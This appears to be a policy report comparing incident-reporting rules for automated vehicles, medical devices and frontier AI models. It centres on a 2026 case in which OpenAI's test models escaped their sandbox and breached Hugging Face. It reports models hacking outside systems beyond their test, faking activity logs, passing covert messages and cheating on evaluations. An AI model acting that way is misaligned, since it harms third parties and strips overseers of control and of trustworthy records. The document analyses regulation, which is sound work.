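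However, a shared format doesn't give companies a reason to use it. McGregor suggests starting with AI security incidents, because governments already have experience collecting reports of software vulnerabilities and companies are less likely to resist. For other harms, voluntary reports will probably remain incomplete because of the legal risk to companies. Governments can require the missing details by law, as some already do for automated vehicles and medical devices.

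## Mandatory incident reports for automated vehicles and medical devices

Since 2021 the US has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles, and it has required reports of harm from medical devices for decades. Most public AI incident databases depend on press coverage instead. Companies still file some required reports late, leave important facts out of others, and never hear about some of the events they are supposed to report.

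### Which crashes companies must report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, collects crash reports under a Standing General Order. The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. It covers *automated driving systems*, which do all the driving, at least in some conditions, as in a robotaxi. It also covers *Level 2* systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver pays attention and stays ready to take over.

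The duty applies to manufacturers and operators that NHTSA names in a list attached to the order. They must report a crash on a public road if the system was on at any point from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. A company therefore can't leave out a crash just because the driver took over moments before impact.

| Most serious result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
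|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an air bag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | Report within 5 days | No report |
| Property damage above $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the automated vehicle crashed alone or struck another vehicle or object | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
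| Less damage, and another vehicle struck the automated one | No report | No report |

If a driver bumps into a stationary robotaxi and causes $600 of damage, for example, the robotaxi company doesn't have to report the crash, but it would have to include it in its monthly reports if the robotaxi had bumped into the driver's car.

The deadline runs from the day a company receives notice of a crash, which may come from the vehicle's own data, a customer, a lawsuit or a news article. The company must meet the deadline even if it hasn't verified the claim. If it never receives notice of a crash, the deadline never starts.

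Before the 2025 amendment, companies had to report many crashes within one day and send an update on the tenth day. They now have five days for the most serious crashes and send updates only when they have new information. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the amendment also added the $1,000 threshold and mostly ended the requirement for several companies to report the same crash. These changes reduce paperwork and duplicate reports, but they make totals from before and after June 2025 hard to compare.

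The amendment also ended monthly reports from companies with nothing new to report. This saves work, but those reports showed that someone at the company had checked. If a company files nothing now, NHTSA can't tell whether the company had no crashes to report or failed to report them.

### What companies may keep confidential

NHTSA publishes most of each report. Companies may ask it to withhold three fields: the version of the automation system, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative of the crash. NHTSA also removes the exact day of the crash and the last six digits of the vehicle identification number from every report.

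These three fields are among the most useful for finding the cause of a crash. Without them, a researcher may know that a car hit a cyclist on a wet road, but not which software was driving or what it did. Landymore's *Government Tells Tesla That This Is Definitely the Last Time* criticises Tesla for withholding so much, including crash narratives, that the public reports are virtually useless. NHTSA still receives this information in full.

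### Why more reports may not mean more danger

Companies reported more than 2,600 crashes involving Level 2 systems from 2021 to August 2025, and 2,308 of them (almost 89%) involved Tesla, according to heise online's *US authority investigates*. NHTSA's current data files start in June 2025, so an up-to-date total since 2021 has to combine them with an archive of reports made under different rules.

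Tesla's share partly reflects its size, since it is the largest maker of partially automated cars on the US market. The number of crashes a company reports also depends on the quality of its data. Some manufacturers receive crash data from their cars almost immediately. Others may learn of a crash only if the owner contacts them, and the owner may not mention that the driver-assistance system was on. NHTSA warns that a company with better data may therefore report more crashes, and that the reports may not be representative of all crashes.

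NHTSA doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles drive. The invented figures below show how much this matters.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven with the system on | 1 billion | 200 million |
| Crashes that meet the reporting criteria | 100 | 40 |
| Share of those crashes the company learns about | 90% | 25% |
| Crashes reported | 90 | 10 |
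| Reported crashes per 100 million miles | 9 | 5 |
| Actual crashes per 100 million miles | 10 | 20 |

Company A reports nine times as many crashes as Company B. Per mile driven, it reports almost twice as many, although its cars actually crash half as often. A fair comparison needs the miles driven and an estimate of how many crashes each company misses. It also needs similar roads, because the risks per mile differ between motorways and city centres.

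Figures that companies publish voluntarily may not supply the missing information. In a letter to NHTSA's administrator, Senator Markey's office (2026) complained of "serious statistical problems" in Tesla's safety data.

### The pedestrian missing from Cruise's reports

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit the pedestrian, who ended up underneath it. The car stopped, then moved again, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet.

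NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the September 2024 settlement with Cruise, describes what the company reported. On 3 October, Cruise gave NHTSA a video that included the aftermath of the collision, and later that day it filed the required one-day report. Neither that report's narrative nor the ten-day report on 11 October mentioned the dragging. Cruise first described it in an updated report on 3 November, a month after the crash.

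NHTSA found the omission by watching the video, which it had requested from Cruise. The reporting rules alone would probably not have exposed it, because Cruise had filed both reports on the crash. A count of reported crashes would therefore have included this one, despite the omission.

| Authority | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) | $112,500 | Withholding information for 15 days |
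| NHTSA | $1.5 million | Incomplete crash reports |
| Federal prosecutors | $500,000 | A false record intended to influence the federal investigation |

The California penalty was the maximum allowed, $7,500 a day, according to Claims Journal (2024). The CPUC had also accused Cruise of misleading the public about its dealings with the commission. In the criminal case, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California) describes a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors typically drop the charge if the company meets certain conditions.

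NHTSA can now fine a company up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a cap of about $139 million for a related series of violations. Cruise left its first report uncorrected for 31 days and its second for 23. At today's maximum rate, the fine for those 54 days would be about $1.5 million, close to what Cruise paid. But the settlement doesn't include the basis for the amount the two sides chose, and it also covered Cruise's earlier reports.

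Cruise reviewed those earlier reports and added missing details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries. NHTSA also required this one company to report every 90 days how many vehicles it operated and how many miles they drove in each postcode, which are the figures needed to calculate a crash rate. Cruise later shut down.

In a separate investigation of Cruise, NHTSA said the company had identified 1,113 reports of conflicts between its vehicles and pedestrians. Only five were collisions with a pedestrian, and three of those caused injuries. Most of the other 1,108 probably fell outside the Standing General Order, which requires reports of crashes but not near misses. Those reports could still help engineers find situations in which the software handles pedestrians badly.

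### Tesla's late reports

On 19 August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla's compliance with the order. It had noticed that Tesla submitted many reports several months or more after the crashes. Most of these reports were due within one or five days of Tesla learning about the crash. Tesla filed many of them in a single batch and others over time. According to NHTSA (2025), Tesla said the delays were due to a problem with its data collection, which it had since fixed.

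NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter sent to Tesla in September, lists 123 possibly late reports, equal to about 5% of the 2,308 Tesla crashes reported by August. A long delay after a crash doesn't prove that a report was late, because the deadline depends on when the company received notice of the crash. NHTSA therefore asked when Tesla first learned of each crash.

Whether Tesla reported late may depend on what counts as learning of a crash. NHTSA understands that some of Tesla's data sources had failed to identify crashes as intended, and that Tesla then searched the older data for them. The order's definition of notice includes information received from vehicles, so Tesla may have been late even if no employee had looked at the data.

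NHTSA could spot the late reports because each one gives the date of the crash, but it needs outside evidence to find crashes that Tesla never reported. In its September letter, NHTSA mentioned allegations that customers had told Tesla about crashes it did not report, and asked for a list of any such cases. In a revised letter in October, NHTSA replaced that request with questions about how Tesla handles complaints and lawsuits that its own data don't support, and which of its data sources might still be incomplete. It also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people and was described in a newspaper article.

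Tesla's answers were due on 21 November 2025. As of early December 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have published a finding or imposed a penalty, so we don't yet know how many of the 123 reports broke the rules or how many crashes are still unreported.

A separate inquiry concerns how Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" system, which still needs an attentive driver, copes with glare and other causes of poor visibility. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all crashes consistently. NHTSA concluded that this could have led to under-reporting of the crashes it was studying. More advanced data systems usually lead to more reports, but only if the company can find the relevant crashes.

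### How reports about medical devices reach the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes reports about medical devices in its Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database. A manufacturer generally has 30 days to report after learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would likely cause such harm if it recurred. The deadline is five working days if urgent action is needed to prevent a serious risk to the public.

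Hospitals and nursing homes must file reports too. They have ten working days to report a death to the FDA and the manufacturer, and they normally report serious injuries to the manufacturer. Individual doctors and patients may report voluntarily.

The device rules therefore cover some near misses, unlike the vehicle order, but they often require more judgement. A car can detect that its air bag has deployed and transmit that fact. Even the doctor who used a piece of software may be unsure whether it contributed to a patient's injury, particularly if the doctor made the final decision.

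*A General Framework for Governing Marketed AI/ML Medical Devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined how well this system works for AI by matching devices on the FDA's list of AI products with reports in MAUDE from 2010 to 2023. It covered more than 800 devices but fewer than 1,000 reports. A handful of devices accounted for the great majority of those reports, and most devices had none.

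A lack of reports about a device is weak evidence that it is safe. Perhaps it works well, or few hospitals use it, or nobody has connected its errors with harm to patients. MAUDE doesn't record how often doctors use each device, so readers can't tell from its data which explanation is right. Babic and colleagues also found that missing information made the existing reports harder to interpret, and concluded that the system was inadequate for assessing the safety of AI devices.

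### Why a gradual loss of accuracy is hard to report

A report about a broken infusion pump can describe a particular machine, a date and a fault. But AI software can become less accurate while running exactly as before, for example if a hospital buys a new scanner that produces slightly different images or starts treating patients who differ from those in the training data.

Suppose a program that looks for cancer in scans is designed to find 90% of cancers, and a hospital uses it on 100 patients with cancer each year. The program will miss about 10 of them even when it works as intended. If it starts to find only 80%, it will miss about 20. Each of the 10 extra misses looks just like an expected one, so no single case shows that anything has changed.

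The change is also hard to notice over short periods. The expected number of missed cancers per month rises from 0.8 to 1.7, an increase that could easily be mistaken for chance. A doctor may discover a missed cancer only a year later, and may reasonably attribute it to the software's known error rate. The FDA might therefore receive no reports even if everyone involved follows the reporting rules.

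Manufacturers and hospitals could find the problem by regularly comparing the program's results with later diagnoses. They would need to record how many patients with cancer the program assessed and how many cancers it missed. A better incident form, with fields for the software version and any recent change in equipment or patients, could help, but it can't replace this monitoring because people fill it in only after noticing harm.

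### What made the vehicle reports more complete

Before the Standing General Order, NHTSA had few sources of prompt crash reports, and what it received varied between manufacturers. Under the order, it received thousands of reports in a common format. The order's specific triggers probably helped, because a company doesn't have to decide whether its software caused a crash before reporting it. The deadlines let NHTSA notice Tesla's delays.

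The effect of penalties is harder to judge. Cruise corrected four other reports after NHTSA challenged its account of the October crash, but that is one company under unusual pressure. Tesla's reporting problems arose even though the order already allowed large daily fines. Fines can discourage a company from hiding a crash it knows about, but they do less to get crashes reported when its systems fail to detect them, unless the company improves those systems in response.

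Independent records exposed the most serious omissions. NHTSA was able to compare Cruise's narrative with a video, and Tesla's filings with a newspaper article. Regulators could routinely check a sample of company reports against police records, insurance claims or, for medical devices, patients' later diagnoses.

NHTSA could also ask every robotaxi company for the mileage figures it required from Cruise. These figures would be harder to collect for Level 2 systems, because many of the cars have limited ability to record when the system is on.

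## Incident-reporting laws for frontier developers and the July 2026 Hugging Face breach

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of the largest AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Only California's law was in force in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. A state official later said the breach did not meet California's threshold for a report. The public learned about the breach because both companies chose to disclose it.

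### What California requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Each involves a frontier model, which is a model above the law's compute threshold.

| Category | What has to happen | Harm required |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Someone accesses, changes or copies the model's weights without permission | Death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophic harm | A "catastrophic risk" becomes real | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
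| Loss of control | The model escapes human control | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception | The model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring | None, but the behaviour must show "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

The deception category has an exception for behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

A catastrophic risk has to involve a frontier model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

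These definitions leave out some very serious events. If a foreign intelligence service copied a developer's best model and nobody was hurt, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft. The catastrophic-harm category probably wouldn't apply even if the weights were worth more than $1 billion, because it covers damage done by a model, not losses from its theft.

Legislators chose this limit. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they responded to opponents' concerns partly by narrowing some categories to events that actually cause harm. The law's whistleblower chapter still has a wider definition, which includes theft of model weights that damages property. But that definition helps decide which employees the law protects, not what a company must report.

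A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The 24-hour rule covers less than it seems to, because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. Suppose a developer learns that criminals have stolen its model and are about to use it against a hospital. Nobody has been hurt yet, so the case fits none of the categories that require harm, and SB 53 doesn't oblige the developer to warn anyone. (It would very likely call the police anyway, and other laws might require it to.)

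The report can be very short. It must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether the event was associated with internal use of a model. The law doesn't require the model's version, the cause, the number of people affected or the company's response. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to.

Reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Its web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a confidential portal that the public can also use. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. Cal OES and the attorney general may share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. They must first give strong weight to trade secrets and security, and CalMatters (2025) notes that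 even legislators may receive redacted copies. Nobody can obtain a report through a public records request.

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with the details anonymised and combined. Anonymising them will be difficult because there are so few frontier developers. If Cal OES received only two reports in a year, almost any detail could identify a company, so the summary might contain little more than a count.

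A count of zero would also be hard to interpret. At a hearing in August 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the law's penalty provision doesn't apply to them.

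### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition of a critical safety incident. They differ mainly in when the reporting period starts, how long it lasts and who receives the report.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Most provisions on 1 January 2027 |
| What starts the deadline | Discovering an incident | Determining, or reasonably believing, that one has occurred | Reasonably believing that one has occurred |
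| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline for imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the report | Cal OES | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Annual summary | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

The New York details come from the insurance publisher IRMI and from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley. The Illinois rules are in the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. Their starting date comes from the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

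The "reasonable belief" test could matter more than the number of days allowed for reporting. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) interprets California's law as requiring a report only once an incident has definitely happened. Suppose a company has good reason to believe on 3 March 2027 that an incident has occurred, but confirms it only on 20 March. New York and Illinois would require a report by 6 March, but on Route Fifty's reading, California would not require one until 4 April.

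New York's office can also issue regulations that require more information after an incident, so its reports may become more useful than California's. New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. All three states exempt incident reports from public records requests.

California and New York both let a developer comply by following a federal reporting rule that the state has approved as equivalent. New York then requires a copy of each federal report, but California doesn't, so a developer could comply with California's law without the incident appearing in California's files.

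All three states use the same definition, so the shorter deadlines don't add any types of reportable event. The definition still doesn't cover a theft of weights that injures nobody.

### How the breach became public

In July 2026, OpenAI's models gained unauthorized internet access during an internal test of their hacking abilities and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

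| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees early signs of unauthorised activity by models |
| 11–12 July | The models break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly reports an intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert starts an investigation at OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public that its models were responsible |
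| 28 July | OpenAI publishes more details |
| 10 August | A state official says the breach did not meet SB 53's threshold |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and outside researchers publish their own |

Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent had accessed some internal datasets and credentials. The company had told law enforcement, but for several days it didn't know which model the agent used. During that time, it could have sent California a report as a member of the public, but it couldn't yet have shown that a frontier model was involved.

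OpenAI (2026) supplied that fact on 21 July. It named two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that it later described as an internal research prototype never meant for release. If the breach was a critical safety incident that OpenAI discovered on 20 July, its report to California was due by 4 August, and a 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 23 July. OpenAI's public statement came before both dates.

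That statement left out a lot. AI executives and researchers soon pressed OpenAI for more details, including how the models had justified what they did, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face then published a 23-page report (Fortune, 2026), and OpenAI's August account was far more detailed than SB 53 would have required.

The outside investigation also had limits. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. That period excludes the early signs in May, although OpenAI disclosed those itself. Mission Local reports that the two groups agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem, so their findings are much better evidence about the models' behaviour than about the company's.

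### Whether SB 53 covered the breach

Three of California's categories clearly don't fit the known facts. The weights and loss-of-control categories require death or injury, and nobody has reported either. Models carried out a cyberattack that no human had directed, which is conduct on the law's catastrophic-risk list, but the damage was far below the $1 billion threshold.

The remaining category is deception. Arnold and Llerena (2026), of the Institute for Law and AI, conclude in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the breach might meet some of the category's conditions but was much less certain to meet all of them.

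**Deceptive techniques.** The models tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen answers, which might count as deceiving the developer. Or they might have been using every available means to solve the task without hiding anything. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public didn't know whether the models had tried to conceal their activity. According to Mission Local, METR's August report found that the models had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That evidence makes this condition much easier to meet.

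Press accounts of SB 53's exception for evaluations differ from the statute. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. It also says the law covers only deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, which leaves out the deception category. Mission Local describes the reportable events as ones that happen outside an evaluation.

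The statute's exception is narrower, applying only to the deception category and only when someone designed the evaluation to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer to subvert its controls. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking on set tasks in an isolated environment. Arnold and Llerena therefore think the exception arguably doesn't apply, and the wording supports them. OpenAI could reply that a hacking test with some safeguards turned off encourages models to look for ways around controls. But if that made every hacking test one "designed to elicit this behavior", the exception would cover far more than its wording suggests.

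Arnold and Llerena consider materially increased catastrophic risk the hardest condition to meet. The breach caused limited financial harm and no injuries, far short of an event that kills dozens of people. They add that almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the possible consequences of its actions. However, SB 53 lists autonomous cyberattacks and evasion of control as routes to catastrophe, and OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

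California's emergency office took the narrower view. Jonathan Snow, deputy director of its Homeland Security Division, told the hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That limit is sensible for ordinary hacking, such as a criminal stealing an AI company's payroll data, but less persuasive when the company's own models carried out the attack.

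Snow spoke more than two weeks before OpenAI and METR published their detailed findings. Those findings make the deception category seem more likely to apply than Snow's statement suggests, though the final condition could still exclude the breach. If Snow was right, there was no duty to report the breach, which is a classification gap. If the deception category did apply, California should have received a report, and its absence would be a reporting gap.

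The breach was much easier to classify under the OECD's broader definition. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), an automated entry dated 20 July, treats it as an incident because it directly harmed property and an organisation's assets. The OECD's monitor could therefore record it before the public knew whose models were responsible. Lawyers were still debating California's definition even after OpenAI had explained much of what happened.

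### Other companies' disclosures

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four similar cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic explained that the models had been told they were in a simulation. It judged their behaviour misaligned but found no attempt at concealment, which would make California's deception category even harder to apply than in OpenAI's case.

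Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had entered another company's systems during a test, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. In September The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Mission Local reports that Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed.

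In July, KQED noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed containment failures, but cautioned that Google DeepMind, Meta and others might have had them too. By the end of September, Google and Meta had confirmed failures of their own.

As with Tesla's crash reports, the number of disclosures doesn't show which company's models are most dangerous. None of these companies has to publish how many tests it runs, and some may have searched their old test records more carefully than others.

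### California's response

Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the OpenAI breach. Only his office can sue for SB 53's civil penalties, so it may have to take a position on the deception category. It could also look at other parts of the law, such as the ban on large developers making materially false or misleading statements about how they follow their own safety frameworks, and the penalties for failing to follow those frameworks. Neither rule depends on whether the breach was a critical safety incident.

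On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It would define these as conduct that could get past an outside organisation's security controls and compromise that organisation's confidential information.

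This definition would cover the Hugging Face breach and, because it includes the word "could", might cover some near misses. But it covers only harm to outsiders. In the same month as the breach, OpenAI's models also gained full administrator access to one of the company's own research clusters. That probably wouldn't count by itself, even though a developer's inability to control its own test systems is an important warning. OpenAI separately asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development. These would address the weakness, but the state wouldn't necessarily learn of each failure.

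OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session, when it was already doubtful that legislators could act in time. A September article in Mission Local, published after the session, describes the law's limits and mentions no amendment, so the change probably didn't pass.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits of large developers' safety practices. Newsom's office points out that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats change, but the Department of Technology's annual recommendations don't have to cover what counts as a critical safety incident.

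### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to track and document serious incidents, and to report relevant information about them to the AI Office without undue delay. They must also report possible corrective measures. A serious incident under the Act is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
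- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This threshold is lower than California's in several ways. One person's serious illness can be enough, even if no one lost control of a model or stole its weights, and property damage must be serious but need not reach $1 billion. The definition still excludes events that could have caused harm but didn't.

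The voluntary code of practice for these models, which OpenAI has signed, adds deadlines for a first report: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. The cybersecurity category explicitly covers cyberattacks and the copying of a model's weights out of the company, including by the model itself. This category fits the Hugging Face breach far better than anything in California's law.

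It is harder to say whether the duty covers a model still in testing. The European Commission expects providers of systemic-risk models to manage risks throughout development, so a model intended for market may be covered before its release. But the Act's exclusion for models used only in research probably exempts OpenAI's research prototype, which the company says caused most of the damage and was never intended for release.

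OpenAI says agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced one of the exploits and copied some private test data from Hugging Face. If OpenAI was already providing GPT-5.6 Sol in the EU, the model's role in the breach might have triggered a report, even though another model was mainly responsible. It would be odd if the EU were entitled to a report on an attack only because a less capable model was also involved.

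Critics complained that the EU learned of the breach from a company's blog post, but that isn't enough to show that OpenAI broke the rules. If OpenAI became aware of its models' involvement on 20 July, the code's five-day limit ran until 25 July, four days after the public statement. Still, officials who learn of an attack when the public does have no head start in protecting other possible victims. KQED reported that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but this doesn't establish when it told the AI Office.

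A separate EU law will require providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses people for credit, to report serious incidents to national authorities. They will normally have 15 days to report, and less time for deaths or serious disruption of infrastructure. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have EU safety rules. Until then, regulators will have few systematic reports of harms from these systems.

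### The case for wider reporting

Arnold and Llerena argue that current state laws require reports too late. Officials will almost certainly already know about an event that has killed people or caused $1 billion of damage. Incidents in the deception category are harder to identify, and a company may need a full investigation to decide whether its model was deceptive and whether catastrophic risk increased, even though the report is meant to start that investigation.

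They would require reports of stolen models and loss of control even when nobody is hurt. They would also cover events that reveal unexpected abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or a failure of safety or security measures. Regulators could revise the list as they learn which events are informative.

The early signs at OpenAI are good evidence for this approach. A team noticed a model's unauthorised internet access in late May. If that had triggered a 15-day reporting deadline, a regulator would have known by mid-June, about a month before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. The regulator could have asked whether OpenAI had contained the problem before running more hacking tests.

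But a reporting deadline works only if the people responsible for reporting recognise an incident. OpenAI says the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't know how significant the models' earlier activity was, so they might not have filed a report either. A law would therefore have to specify when one team's knowledge counts as the company's, much as the US vehicle rules count data received from a car as notice of a crash.

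The biggest practical objection is the number of reports. METR has found that models routinely try to cheat on its hardest tests, as Arnold and Llerena note. Suppose a developer runs 1 million test tasks a month and models try to get around a restriction in 0.1% of them. A duty to report every attempt would produce 1,000 reports a month from one company. If only one in 1,000 of those attempts affected an outside system, a duty limited to such cases would produce a single report. (These figures are invented.)

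How a law counts events also affects what regulators learn from reports. Mission Local reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. A regulator would learn much more from one report explaining how they worked together than from 700 separate forms.

A reasonable compromise would require a prompt report when a model enters an outside system without permission or escapes its test environment, or when someone steals its weights. Developers could report less serious attempts as totals every three months, with the number of tests they ran. California already has a suitable channel in the confidential risk summaries that large developers send to Cal OES.

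Confidentiality is also a concern. A prompt report might describe an unfixed software flaw, and an attacker who obtained the report could use the flaw against other companies. Regulators could accept a brief first notice and get the technical details after the flaw is fixed. Arnold and Llerena suggest a similar two-stage process so that staff can deal with an emergency before writing a full account. Later publication could still leave out trade secrets.

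Wider duties could also discourage companies from looking for problems, since a developer with good monitoring would have more to report and might attract more criticism. Arnold and Llerena would let companies combine and anonymise some reports, and set minimum standards for risk assessments so that a company couldn't avoid reporting by skipping them. The minimum standards are probably more important, because anonymity wouldn't make a careless company look for problems.

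Reports also do little good if they go to an office that can't act on them. A state emergency agency may have few people who can judge whether a model's behaviour is a serious warning, and Arnold and Llerena expect the federal government to lead on threats to national security. They criticise state laws that restrict sharing companies' internal risk assessments. Illinois, for example, limits access to staff with a specific need to know. They suggest giving federal officials, and in some cases close allies, access to the relevant information while protecting the companies' secrets.

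## How reports can be checked

A regulator can test a report against records that the company didn't write, such as the video that exposed the omission in Cruise's crash reports. Detecting a missing report is harder because there is no document to test. Most current methods are better at confirming filed reports than at detecting missing ones.

### What the EU can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has had three main powers over providers of general-purpose models, given here from least to most severe (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can demand documents and other information. If the answers are insufficient, or the scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92, using independent experts if it wishes. The provider must then give access to the model, which can include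 its source code. Under Article 93, the Office can require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mondaq explains that it applies to providers that ignore a request or give inaccurate, incomplete or misleading answers. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for refusing a request, but Article 101 of the Act sets a single maximum.

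The AI Office can use the penalty for incomplete answers against companies that fail to report incidents. If it asks a company for every incident in the past year and the company intentionally or negligently leaves one out, the omission is itself an offence. The Office still needs other evidence to discover the omission.

### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers. Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that a Commission spokesman had confirmed the requests. Mondaq's date probably comes from a LinkedIn post by Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen, which *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026) places on the weekend before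 1 September.

The requests went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia. Virkkunen said that about 10 companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety, and about 20 received questions about copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts with AI Lab Security Requests* lists the safety topics:

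- how the company protects a model from theft by people or other AI systems
- what access it gives outside evaluators
- what it does about their safety recommendations
- how it monitors the model's use after release

The copyright questions went to companies that hadn't published a detailed summary of their training data or taken part in informal talks, according to Mondaq. The AI Office could identify these companies easily because the summary has to be public. Compute notifications are confidential, so an outsider can't tell which companies have failed to submit one.

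On 6 November the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped their test environments. It asked how many incidents had happened, which took place in Europe and which models were involved. The companies replied, and by 9 November the AI Office was analysing their answers, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

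Virkkunen said both companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. An information request can't uncover incidents that the company itself hasn't noticed.

As of early December 2026, the European Commission does not appear to have announced a formal investigation, a compulsory model evaluation or a fine. It prefers to start with technical discussions and use its formal powers when those aren't enough, so the lack of fines after four months is weak evidence about whether companies are complying.

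### Testing a model directly

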